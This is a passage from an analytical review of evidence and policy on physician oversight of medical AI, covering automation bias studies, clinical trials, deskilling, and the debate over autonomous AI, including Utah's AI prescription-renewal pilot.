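Careful review makes care safer, but poor review makes it considerably more dangerous than no review. Correct outputs outnumber errors by 19 to 1, so small changes in *r*, the share of correct outputs the physician overrules, matter a great deal. Review lowers the error rate only if *r* is less than a nineteenth of *c*, the share of errors the physician catches. For a physician who catches 60% of errors, that limit is about 3.2% of correct outputs, and for one who catches 30%, it is about 1.6%. The limit falls as AI improves. If the system is wrong in 1% of cases, a physician who catches 60% of its errors still does net harm by overruling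 more than about 0.6% of its correct outputs.

The model assumes that every output is either right or wrong, that a physician who catches an error replaces it with the right answer, and that *c* and *r* are the same for easy and hard cases. Its least realistic assumption is that all errors are equally harmful. The poor reviewer in the table prevents 150 errors and causes 475, but this review would still reduce total harm if a prevented error were, on average, more than about 3.2 times as harmful as an introduced one. That might be true of a physician who misses minor errors but always notices a lethal dose. The model also leaves out the time that review takes, and it compares review with AI alone, whereas in most clinics today the alternative is a physician alone.

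### How often do physicians catch the errors?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. This bias lowers *c*. Researchers usually measure the bias by deliberately giving physicians faulty advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this kind, which ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. Physicians whose suggestions were all sound averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with some faulty suggestions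 averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively. About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The errors probably lowered scores in the three faulty cases by more than the average difference, because the other three suggestions were sound.

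An older experiment on mammograms found a much bigger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects physicians' reasoning, describes the experiment. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

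The share of ratings that were correct when the advice was wrong is roughly the model's *c*, so *c* was about 20% for beginners and 46% for experts in the experiment. Both figures may be too low for ordinary practice. The readings had no consequences for patients, and the advice was wrong far more often than a real product's would be.

Errors of omission are especially hard to catch. A physician can disagree with a wrong suggestion, but when the software misses a tumour, it leaves the area unmarked, just as it would healthy tissue. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews, ten breast-screening readers from England's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers detected a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that a missing alert can mislead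 physicians as much as a wrong one.

Omissions are also common in written advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 100 cases based on real requests from general physicians to specialists. Up to 24.6% of a model's responses could have caused severe harm if someone followed them directly, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. A physician who only checks whether each recommendation is sensible will miss most of these errors.

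Good AI may also make people less watchful. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns of "vigilance decrement", in which clinicians who rarely see an error gradually stop looking for one. If this happens, *c* would fall as AI improves, just when, under the model, reviewers need to be more careful.

Wrong advice is sometimes less damaging. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people interpreting X-rays, accuracy rose by 13.4 points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback, or 9.6 points among students. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. Physicians may find it hard to reject confident advice when they are unsure themselves.

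### Do explanations help?

The WMA expects explainability, the extent to which a person can learn why a system gave a particular output, to build trust and help physicians use AI responsibly. However, according to *AI Consilium* (2026), when Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations in a randomised study, the clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate. Adding visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

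Citations can mislead as well. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system that answers questions about skin disease and shows passages from guidelines and textbooks as support. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw the AI's answers and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answers, and could change their own answers.

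In 48 decisions, the physicians were initially right and the AI was wrong. They kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomise how convincing the sources looked, so the effect could be smaller than it appears. Still, a source about the right disease can seem to prove an answer it doesn't establish, and few physicians in a busy clinic will have time to read it closely.

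The same study makes it possible to estimate both quantities in the model. Its counts imply that the AI was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions, and that physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of those, so *c* was about 34%. The AI was right in the other 644, and physicians ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of them, so *r* was about 10%. The error rates were:

- 29.2% for physicians alone
- 17.4% for physicians after seeing the AI's answer
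- 12.5% for the AI alone

The AI helped these physicians a great deal, but their review made its answers less accurate. To match its accuracy, they would have had to reject fewer than 5% of its correct answers. More of their final errors came from rejecting correct advice (67) than from accepting wrong advice (61), so automation bias accounted for only about half of these errors. The test used multiple-choice questions, and physicians committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which may have made them more stubborn. No control group reconsidered their answers without the AI, so some of the improvement may not have come from the AI.

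### Physicians, AI and both together

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, first drew wide attention to the pattern in 2024. The researchers randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through difficult written cases using either their usual resources or those resources plus GPT-4. The median scores were 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that physicians had written poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions, but did not test these explanations. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the trial is mainly of historical interest.

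Physicians with AI have done better in later trials, two of which *AI Consilium* summarises. In a trial on managing patients' care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, some physicians consulted the AI first and others used it as a second opinion, and both groups did better than physicians with conventional resources. Neither trial showed that physicians with AI reliably do better than AI alone.

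Everett's trial suggests that AI assistance can work whether physicians see the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) supports this, as physicians' accuracy improved substantially whether they used AI during their reasoning or after it. But when physicians in that study were initially wrong, they corrected themselves with the AI's help in only 35% to 47% of cases, depending on the physician.

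Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with 101 US physicians who were not specialists in the problems they were given. Each physician wrote management plans for six cases: two with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Access to AI improved the plans, and the improvement was larger among physicians who used it, but assisted physicians still scored below many AI systems working alone. On average they exchanged only 1.8 rounds of messages with the AI, and they often left its good recommendations out of their plans. Adding everything the AI recommended would have made their plans better than either the ones they wrote or the AI's, because the physicians and the AI made different mistakes.

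The scoring may have been somewhat hard on the physicians, although the same automated grader scored the AI systems. The grader often counted an action as missing if the plan implied it but did not state it, which could penalise the short notes that doctors write for each other.

None of this shows that hospitals could safely remove the physician. A written case contains facts that someone has collected, whereas a physician in a clinic has to examine the patient, notice what the patient has not mentioned and decide which details matter. If the AI works from a poor history, its answer may be wrong for reasons that only the person in the room can see. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) adds that many participants in such studies had never used advanced AI before, and it calls for studies in live clinics. *AI Consilium* cites reviews from 2026 which found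 that clinicians did better on average with language models, but results varied widely between studies and there was a substantial risk that unfavourable results went unpublished.

### What happens with real patients?

The best evidence from routine care comes from breast screening in Sweden. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial randomised about 106,000 women to standard screening or screening with AI. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

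According to Sánchez, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Some of the cancers they found might never have caused harm, so a more informative measure is how many women develop a cancer between screenings, since many of these are cancers that the screening missed. Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet in January 2026 that there were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. AI screening was no worse by this measure, but the difference could be due to chance. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

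This result is encouraging for the WMA's approach, because at least one physician looked at every image and patients did at least as well. However, the trial also reduced human review, since most women had one reader instead of two. It had no AI-only group, so it cannot show how much the remaining radiologist contributed. It also did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

A large study in Kenya is closer to ordinary primary care. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi that used OpenAI's model, reported results from nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. The software checked clinicians' notes and decisions in the background and warned about possible mistakes. Physicians who later assessed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the software. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not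 differ clearly between the groups.

The users in Kenya were mostly clinical officers, not physicians, so a strict reading of the WMA's rule would have made the tool unworkable in those clinics. The study also reversed the usual roles by having the AI review the human's work. A clinician who ignores a useless warning loses a few seconds, and one who ignores a good warning is no worse off than without the tool. The main danger is that clinicians follow a wrong warning or come to rely on the software to catch their mistakes.

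### Is human oversight mostly symbolic?

In *Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint in The Lancet, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue that human oversight of medical AI reassures people more than it protects them. They give three reasons. Clinicians lack the time and institutional support to question an algorithm's output, so they defer to it. AI can spread existing inequalities on a scale that no individual clinician could. And people usually think of oversight as the work of one neutral reviewer, who is unlikely to notice harms to particular groups, such as patients who face more than one kind of disadvantage.

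The third reason may be the most damaging to the WMA's rule, because it would apply even to a careful physician with plenty of time. Sánchez describes an audit of an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm treated past spending as a measure of illness. Because less money is spent on Black patients at the same level of illness, it selected too few of them. In a simulation that used a direct measure of illness instead, Black patients' share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A physician reviewing one patient's score at a time could hardly have discovered this bias.

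*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) shows why a physician who doubts the AI may still accept its finding. In its example, an endocrinologist examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and thinks it is a harmless cyst, but the AI flags it as probably cancer. If the physician accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the physician overrides it, the physician must document the reasons and reassure the patient, and may be liable if the AI was right. Accepting is easier. This pressure probably reduces *r* as well as *c*, since physicians who rarely overrule the AI will also rarely overrule it wrongly. But their review then adds cost without changing much.

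According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II argues that current oversight relies too heavily on individual clinicians to review each recommendation. Abulibdeh and colleagues write that in poorer countries, where clinicians see very many patients, requiring constant human oversight is unrealistic and may even increase risk.

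A defender of the WMA's rule could accept most of this and still want a physician involved. In the dermatology study, physicians kept their correct answer about 65% of the time when the AI contradicted it. Rushed approval is partly a result of staffing, which hospitals can change, and the Swedish trial shows that AI can save time as well as take it up. Besides catching errors, physicians can ask the patient another question. Even the Lancet critique does not propose removing them. It suggests treating AI as one input to a clinical discussion, giving community bodies the power to suspend harmful systems, and imposing liability on the institutions that build and deploy AI.

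This is a good reason to keep physician review, but not to rely on it as the main safeguard. If physicians catch between a fifth and a half of errors, as the experiments above suggest, at least half will get past them. The quality of the AI then matters more than a physician's approval of its output, and hospitals and regulators need other ways to find the errors that physicians miss.

### When does review work?

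Duke University's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a proposal by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen. They identify four conditions for effective human judgement: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. *Beyond Automation* has a similar list and adds independence.

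The 2025 statement does well on authority and the ability to intervene, and it covers knowledge by demanding AI literacy. It is weakest on time, because the WMA neither limits how many outputs one physician may review in a day nor asks hospitals to reserve time for review. A hospital could satisfy the definition with a physician who approves an output every few seconds.

The experiments suggest two more conditions. One is that the AI's output should be easy to check. Sánchez points out that in mammography and colonoscopy, the AI points to a particular spot for the physician to inspect. With an open-ended diagnosis, checking the answer takes much the same reasoning as working it out independently. This could explain why AI has helped more in mammography and colonoscopy, although no trial has tested the idea directly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people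 defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify.

The other condition is relevant experience. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice more than twice as often as beginners, and students did worse than average in the X-ray study. The WMA's definition requires only a medical licence. An experienced radiographer might review a mammogram more safely than a physician who rarely sees one, though these studies did not compare the two.

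Hospitals also need to know whether their own physicians' review works. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends using records of reviewers' edits, overrides and acceptances. However, good and poor reviewers can have similar override rates. In the model above, the careful reviewer overrides 4.9% of outputs and the poor reviewer 6.25%, yet the poor reviewer ends up with more than twice as many errors. To tell them apart, the hospital would need independent experts to judge a sample of both the accepted and the overridden outputs.

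A second AI system could do some of the checking. Wu and colleagues found that having one model review another's work could reduce potential harm if the final reviewer was a strong model. Combinations of models from different companies did better than models from one company that reviewed their own work, probably because their mistakes overlapped less. Such a check could run on every output and would not be affected by fatigue, and the WMA's rule would allow it as an addition to the physician's review.

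### Do physicians lose their skills?

Deskilling would undermine the WMA's rule over time, because a physician who can no longer do a task unaided would struggle to judge whether the AI has done it well.

The main evidence comes from a 2025 study in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. It covered four centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after, 1,443 procedures in all by 19 experienced endoscopists. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards, or about one fewer patient with a detected adenoma for every 17 examined.

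The researchers looked back at existing records and did not randomise anyone, so differences between the two periods in the patients, the season or the organisation of the clinics may have affected the results. The fall remained after statistical adjustment for some of these differences, but three months is too short to show whether it lasts. The study also cannot show why the fall happened. The endoscopists may have lost some skill, or they may have paid less attention because they were used to software alerting them.

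Even if the fall is real, AI could still be a net benefit. In one randomised trial, AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, and in another from 20.3% to 29.1%. A clinic with gains of that size with AI and a six-point loss without it would find more adenomas overall if it used AI in more than about 30% to 40% of its colonoscopies. This is a rough estimate because the numbers come from different countries and patients. The patients worse off would be those whose clinic had no AI that day, or whose doctor had moved to a hospital without it.

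Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 and found only this one study that directly measured physicians' unaided performance after they had used AI. So far there is no good evidence about other specialties or about trainees, who may be at greater risk because they could come to depend on AI before learning to work without it.

### Would the WMA's remedies help?

To protect skills, the WMA recommends refresher training, periodic practice and backup procedures for when an AI system fails. Refresher training is a sensible precaution, but the Polish study did not test whether it prevents or reverses a decline. It would probably help if the endoscopists had lost skill. If the endoscopists had only become less attentive, a yearly simulator session might do little, and regular days without AI might work better.

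A hospital could monitor the problem by measuring how physicians perform without AI, as Sánchez also proposes, but it would need a lot of data. If an endoscopist did 40 colonoscopies without AI, the margin of error on their detection rate would be about 14 points either way, far too wide to reveal a six-point fall. The hospital would have to combine the results of many physicians, so it could learn that skills were declining in the department but not which physicians were affected.

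Failover procedures need staff as well as skills. If a screening programme adopted the Swedish method and cut its radiologists' hours by 44%, an AI failure would leave them time for only slightly more than one reading per woman, instead of the standard two. The programme would have to delay screening, accept single reading without AI or pay for spare capacity. The WMA asks for a documented procedure but does not mention this problem, which is likely to grow as hospitals come to rely on the savings.

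AI literacy is the remedy with the most direct evidence, but that evidence is mixed at best. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had taken a 20-hour course that covered this problem, and planted errors still misled them. Training of this length is therefore not sufficient protection, though it may still help. Because all the participants had taken the course, the trial could not show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), which describes a pilot exercise for second-year medical students, notes that research on automation bias at this stage of training is still limited.

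The WMA ran a five-session webinar series on AI in 2025, but the account in its journal doesn't show whether participants became better at spotting errors. Mathew and Ehrenfeld write there that the series aimed to help clinicians build confidence and a grounded understanding of AI. The hosts chose a conversational format over lectures, and the first session included advice on how the wording of a question affects an AI's answer. Mathew and Ehrenfeld report no attendance figures and no test of what participants learned. Confidence is also a doubtful goal by itself, since a physician who feels more at ease with AI may check it less.

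Researchers could run a better test fairly cheaply by randomly assigning physicians to training or no training and giving both groups a mixture of correct and faulty AI advice. This would show whether training helps physicians reject bad advice, and whether it also makes them reject more good advice. The WMA already calls for mandatory AI training throughout physicians' careers, so it would be worth finding out which kind works before national associations build their courses.

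## Should any medical AI act without a physician's review?

The preamble to the WMA's 2025 statement allows AI to perform some well-defined tasks independently, but the WMA does not name any. In the United States, physicians' organisations, state officials and companies argued for much of 2026 about which tasks those could be. The main physicians' organisations want a physician to stay in charge of clinical decisions. Their opponents, some of them physicians, would let AI make certain decisions alone while people supervise the system as a whole.

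### The case for mandatory review

In June 2026, delegates at the American Medical Association (AMA) annual meeting told the association to seek laws on autonomous and semiautonomous AI in diagnosis, prescribing and care management. According to Henry, in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, such tools would have to work within a physician-led team and "at the direction of the treating physician". They would also need auditable data showing they are safe and effective. The proposal came from Texas. Pierce, in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, reports that the Texas Medical Association had already opposed AI as an independent tool for diagnosis or prescribing.

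The AMA's wording is looser than the WMA's definition. Under the AMA's wording, a physician could direct a system to renew a patient's blood pressure tablets for a year without reading each renewal. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, described the position more strictly in August, saying that "physicians have to be in the loop" in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

One reason for this view is responsibility to the patient. Philip Bernard, who chairs the Texas association's committee on health technology and AI, told Pierce that handing a physician's decisions to autonomous agents would end in "the breakdown of the patient-physician relationship". The AMA made a related argument in *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), a framework it released in August with the Digital Medicine Society. The AMA expects individual tasks to change but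 the physician's responsibilities, such as human connection and clinical judgement, to stay much the same.

Another reason is that a physician may have information that a system lacks. The Utah Medical Board (2026), which advises the state on physicians' licences, objected on these grounds to a pilot in which AI renews prescriptions. Each refill, it wrote, requires someone to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the medicine still works. Otherwise a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. A chatbot has only the patient's answers to its questions and whatever else the patient chooses to mention, whereas a doctor who has known the patient for years may notice weight loss or confusion.

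Whyte has also appealed to trust, which he called "the foundation" of medicine in a Salt Lake Tribune passage quoted in Henry's article. He argued that patients must be able to trust that a technology is safe, effective and subject to meaningful oversight. This is a strong argument for testing AI rigorously but a weaker one for reviewing every output, because patients might come to trust a well-tested system that works alone.

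The last reason is that errors are hard to correct at scale. A physician's bad prescribing habit harms only that physician's patients, but an AI system with the same habit could affect patients at every clinic that uses it, perhaps for months before anyone connects the cases. Review gives someone a chance to stop each wrong decision. But reviewers who see one patient at a time can easily miss a fault common to all the cases, as with the algorithm that selected too few Black patients for extra care. A developer can also correct software everywhere much faster than a profession can change its habits. The scale of the risk is therefore a reason to monitor the whole system closely, whether or not a physician also reviews each case.

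The physicians' organisations also care about vocabulary. In a press release titled *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor*, the AMA distinguishes AI as a tool that supports healthcare from the practice of medicine. The distinction matters legally because US law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. Much of American medicine has adopted the AMA's preferred term, "augmented intelligence", which casts AI as an assistant. On 1 October 2026, six organisations issued a joint statement on the subject, published by the American College of Physicians (ACP) as *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026). The signatories were the AMA, ACP, the American College of Surgeons, and the national bodies for family physicians, paediatricians, and obstetricians and gynaecologists.

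A month earlier, the ACP had accepted that AI can make care better and more efficient, according to the ACP's (2026) announcement of its ethics paper. But it wanted independent clinical judgement to govern the use of AI and rejected AI as a substitute for that judgement, Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026) reports.

### The case for supervised autonomy

Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health policy adviser, and his co-authors made the opposite case in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026. According to Axios, they argued that generative AI "rivals or outperforms" doctors at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They expect AI to be ready to do such work alone, and better than physicians, "in some, maybe many, workflows by 2030".

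They also opposed keeping physicians alongside the AI as a safeguard. According to a summary by the Advisory Board (2026), a healthcare research firm, they argue that physicians will probably add errors by overruling the AI when it is right. The dermatology study discussed earlier fits this prediction. However, much of the evidence comes from written cases, which leave out gathering information from patients, the first of Emanuel's five tasks.

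Whyte answered that medicine, which he called "an art", is more than performing a diagnostic test. This does not really answer the argument, because prescribing and managing chronic disease also go well beyond performing a test. He also asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Probably few would, but an advocate of autonomous AI could agree and still want it to renew a stable patient's cholesterol tablets.

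Fortune (2026) reports that Utah's officials mainly wanted their pilot to cut costs, prevent gaps in medication and relieve overstretched clinicians in rural areas. Doctronic built the pilot's AI. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz, a physician, said in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* that easier renewals would improve outcomes "by improving medication compliance and reducing unnecessary emergency room visits".

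His co-founder Matt Pavelle said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that failure to take medication as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States and costs $100 billion. He attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting the prescription. On those figures, removing every such difficulty would prevent at most 37,500 deaths a year. AI renewals could prevent only some of them, because Pavelle's 30% includes people who cannot afford the medicine.

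The argument that unreviewed AI would widen access to care is strongest where no physician is available to review it, such as in rural clinics run by clinical officers. Patients there may otherwise face a long wait or get no care, so a system somewhat worse than a good physician could still help them. But these places also have the fewest people who would notice if the system made mistakes.

### Eye screening and chest X-rays

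Autonomous AI in medicine predates the current debate. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. It refers the patient to a specialist or advises another screening in a year. No physician interprets the images first, so a clinic without an eye specialist can use it. The authorisation covered only adults with diabetes not already diagnosed with retinopathy, and the software gives no result if the photographs are too poor.

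Abràmoff and colleagues tested the diabetic retinopathy software on 900 people in primary care clinics and published the results in npj Digital Medicine in 2018. It detected 87.2% of cases that were more than mild and correctly cleared 90.7% of the other patients. If 200 of 1,000 patients had more-than-mild disease, software with this accuracy would miss about 26 of them and send about 74 other people to a specialist unnecessarily. Whether that is acceptable depends on the alternative, since it is worse than having a careful specialist see everyone but better than no examination. Even Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the AMA and a leading defender of the physician's role, gave a tool that scans for diabetic retinopathy as a promising example of AI in Becker's Hospital Review's *‘Physicians who use AI will replace those who don’t,’ AMA chief says*.

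In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays without a radiologist if it is highly confident that they are normal and leaves the rest to radiologists. In a 2023 study in Radiology, Plesner and colleagues tested it on past X-rays of 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. ChestLink identified 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays but cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones, so it would have saved radiologists fewer than a tenth of their reports.

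ChestLink would have passed 130 X-rays as normal, but ten of them, or one in 13, were abnormal. That share is high partly because most X-rays in the study were abnormal, and it would be lower in a clinic where most patients were healthy. The hospitals' original reports had missed more than a quarter of the abnormal X-rays. The study was retrospective, so it cannot show what would have happened to patients if the AI had reported alone.

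In both examples, the AI's unreviewed decision is usually that the patient does not need a doctor yet. The main danger is false reassurance, because months may pass before anyone else looks at the case.

### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions. Patients confirm that they are in Utah, name the drug, upload identification and a selfie, and pay $4, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026). The AI then checks the prescription history and asks the patient clinical questions. It also looks for reasons not to renew and passes uncertain cases to human clinicians, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026).

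In Utah, Doctronic's AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only for a drug that a licensed clinician has already prescribed. About 190 common drugs qualify, including psychiatric medicines and birth control, but injectable drugs do not. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company follows a contract that includes safety and privacy protections.

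Doctronic's prescription-renewal pilot in Utah has three phases. In the first, planned to cover the first 250 patients, physicians review every renewal. In the second, Doctronic checks a 10% sample of cases, and the third relies on random sampling. Fortune's description of the pilot as "no doctor required" was premature. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) told the Medical Board that a licensed physician approves each renewal before it goes to a pharmacy, and Fierce Healthcare found that the pilot was still in the first phase seven months after it began. At that point, the pilot therefore still satisfied even the strict reading of the WMA's rule.

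Fierce Healthcare also reports the results of the first five months. The table converts the percentages into approximate numbers for every 100 requests.

| Decision by the AI | Physicians' view | Requests per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (72) | First physician agreed | 66 |
| | Second physician agreed after the first asked for more information | 4 |
| | Neither agreed | 2 |
| Do not renew (28) | Physician agreed | 19 |
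| | Physician thought the AI overly cautious | 9 |

This is a good start, and the AI's most common mistake was being too cautious. But there were few cases, and the physicians who reviewed them worked with Doctronic. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could not easily tell whether it had not asked about something important. The state has begun an independent review.

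Oskowitz said the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. This would help some of the nine patients whom the AI turned away unnecessarily, but it would probably also increase the number of renewals that neither physician would approve. At the reported rate, 10,000 requests would already lead to more than 200 such renewals. They might be harmless, since a physician who wants more information has not found a mistake, but physicians would never see most of them in the later phases.

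Doctronic's earlier evidence was less relevant because suggesting a treatment for a new complaint is different from noticing that a long-standing treatment no longer suits the patient. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that this evidence, a 2025 company study of urgent-care video consultations, impressed Utah's Department of Commerce. The AI reached the same diagnosis as clinicians in four out of five cases, and its treatment plan agreed with theirs in 99%.

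The Medical Board was angry about the process as well as the risk. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that its members learned of the pilot from the news and that 11 of them signed a letter asking the state to halt it. The pilot's oversight board had five AI specialists and no doctors. The state refused to stop the pilot but later set up a joint working group with the Medical Board.

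### Does the rule protect patients or physicians?

A sceptic might say that a physicians' organisation would naturally conclude that physicians must stay in charge, and some evidence supports this suspicion. The AMA's delegates ordered a study of how autonomous AI and its licensing might affect "the profession and the patient-physician relationship", so they were openly concerned about the profession as well as patients. The AMA's August framework has the heading "An Enduring Scope of Practice", and scope of practice is the usual term for what each health profession may legally do. The WMA also resists letting other health professionals diagnose and prescribe, so its objection cannot be only to machines.

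The effect on income is less clear. Physicians often aren't paid separately for renewing a prescription between appointments, and many would be glad to lose the work. But a physician who requires an appointment before each renewal can charge for the appointment, and a $4 service would compete with that income. Doctronic has a financial interest too. A resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) cites a report that the company raised $20 million in 2025 to bring an "AI doctor" to the masses.

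A self-interested rule can still be right, but the WMA's rule does not look like one designed only for safety. A rule designed only for safety would allow review by anyone good at catching errors, and it would end for a task once evidence showed that review no longer helped. The WMA's rule excludes an experienced pharmacist from the final review of a drug warning, and it would still apply if AI became far more reliable than physicians. The AMA has been more open to evidence. Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA* (2026) reports that the AMA's position in October was that agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out tasks with some independence, must earn clinical authority through evidence.

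Physicians can reply that their training and accountability justify their authority. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania, who does not oppose AI prescribing, told Perrone that AI should meet rigorous standards like those for doctors, who train and are tested for years before they receive a licence. A physician who prescribes recklessly can also lose that licence. Utah, by contrast, suspended the ordinary rules on professional conduct for the company and relied on a contract.

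The point about accountability is serious, although a state could impose duties on a company without requiring a physician to read every output. The point about training is harder to apply to a narrow task. Training matters to patients because it leads to good decisions, and researchers can measure those decisions directly for a task like renewing prescriptions. If AI made fewer harmful mistakes than physicians in a fair test, the physicians' longer education would not be a good reason to prefer them. That education would still matter when a patient's problem was outside the task, for example if someone who asked for more antidepressants was at risk of suicide.

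### Could an AI system hold a licence?

Bressman described Utah's pilot as "giving something that is not human a medical license", whatever the state called it. Some people would explicitly license AI, somewhat as states license clinicians. In a discussion paper published in August 2026, the FDA considered assessing medical devices based on generative AI in a similar way to how physicians are assessed, Axios reports.

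A licensing system for AI could borrow steps from medical training. An AI would first pass tests on the work it would do. It would then treat real patients under close supervision, as a newly qualified doctor does, and receive a licence for a limited set of tasks. The licensing body could widen the licence after good results or suspend it after bad ones. Utah's three phases already resemble a short residency.

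This might suit general-purpose AI better than ordinary device approval, which usually depends on a fixed intended use. A language model that can answer almost any medical question has no single obvious use to test. But an examination reveals less about a machine than about a person. Someone who passes a difficult medical examination almost certainly also understands simple things the examination didn't cover. An AI system might score higher and then fail on an oddly worded request.

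A licence also normally belongs to one person, who treats a limited number of patients. One AI system could treat millions, and its developer could replace the underlying model overnight. The licensing body would have to decide which updates require a new examination. Suspending a licence would also be difficult, because every patient who depended on the system would lose it on the same day. The threat of suspension could deter only the company, so its managers would have to bear the consequences.

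The AMA opposes an AI physician. The resolution that mentioned Doctronic's funding asked for model laws to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the state licensing bodies, from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". The delegates' directive in June called only for a study of licensing. However, the AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* presents it as new policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician. That policy does not rule out a limited permit under another name.

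### Which tasks, what proof and who monitors?

Few advocates of autonomous AI want it to run an emergency room, and the AMA's conditions would allow a physician to delegate some work to it. The argument is mostly about tasks in between, such as prescription renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* calls them "the kind of administrative work that often slows down clinics", while the Medical Board considers each one a clinical decision. Either description can be accurate, depending on whether the patient's condition has changed, and the AI has to find that out.

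Access to the patient's full medical record might help. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered making such access a condition of the pilot, and compared the benefits with the information clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair because human prescribers may also renew drugs without seeing the patient or a complete record, but if clinicians often work with too little information, matching them is a modest standard.

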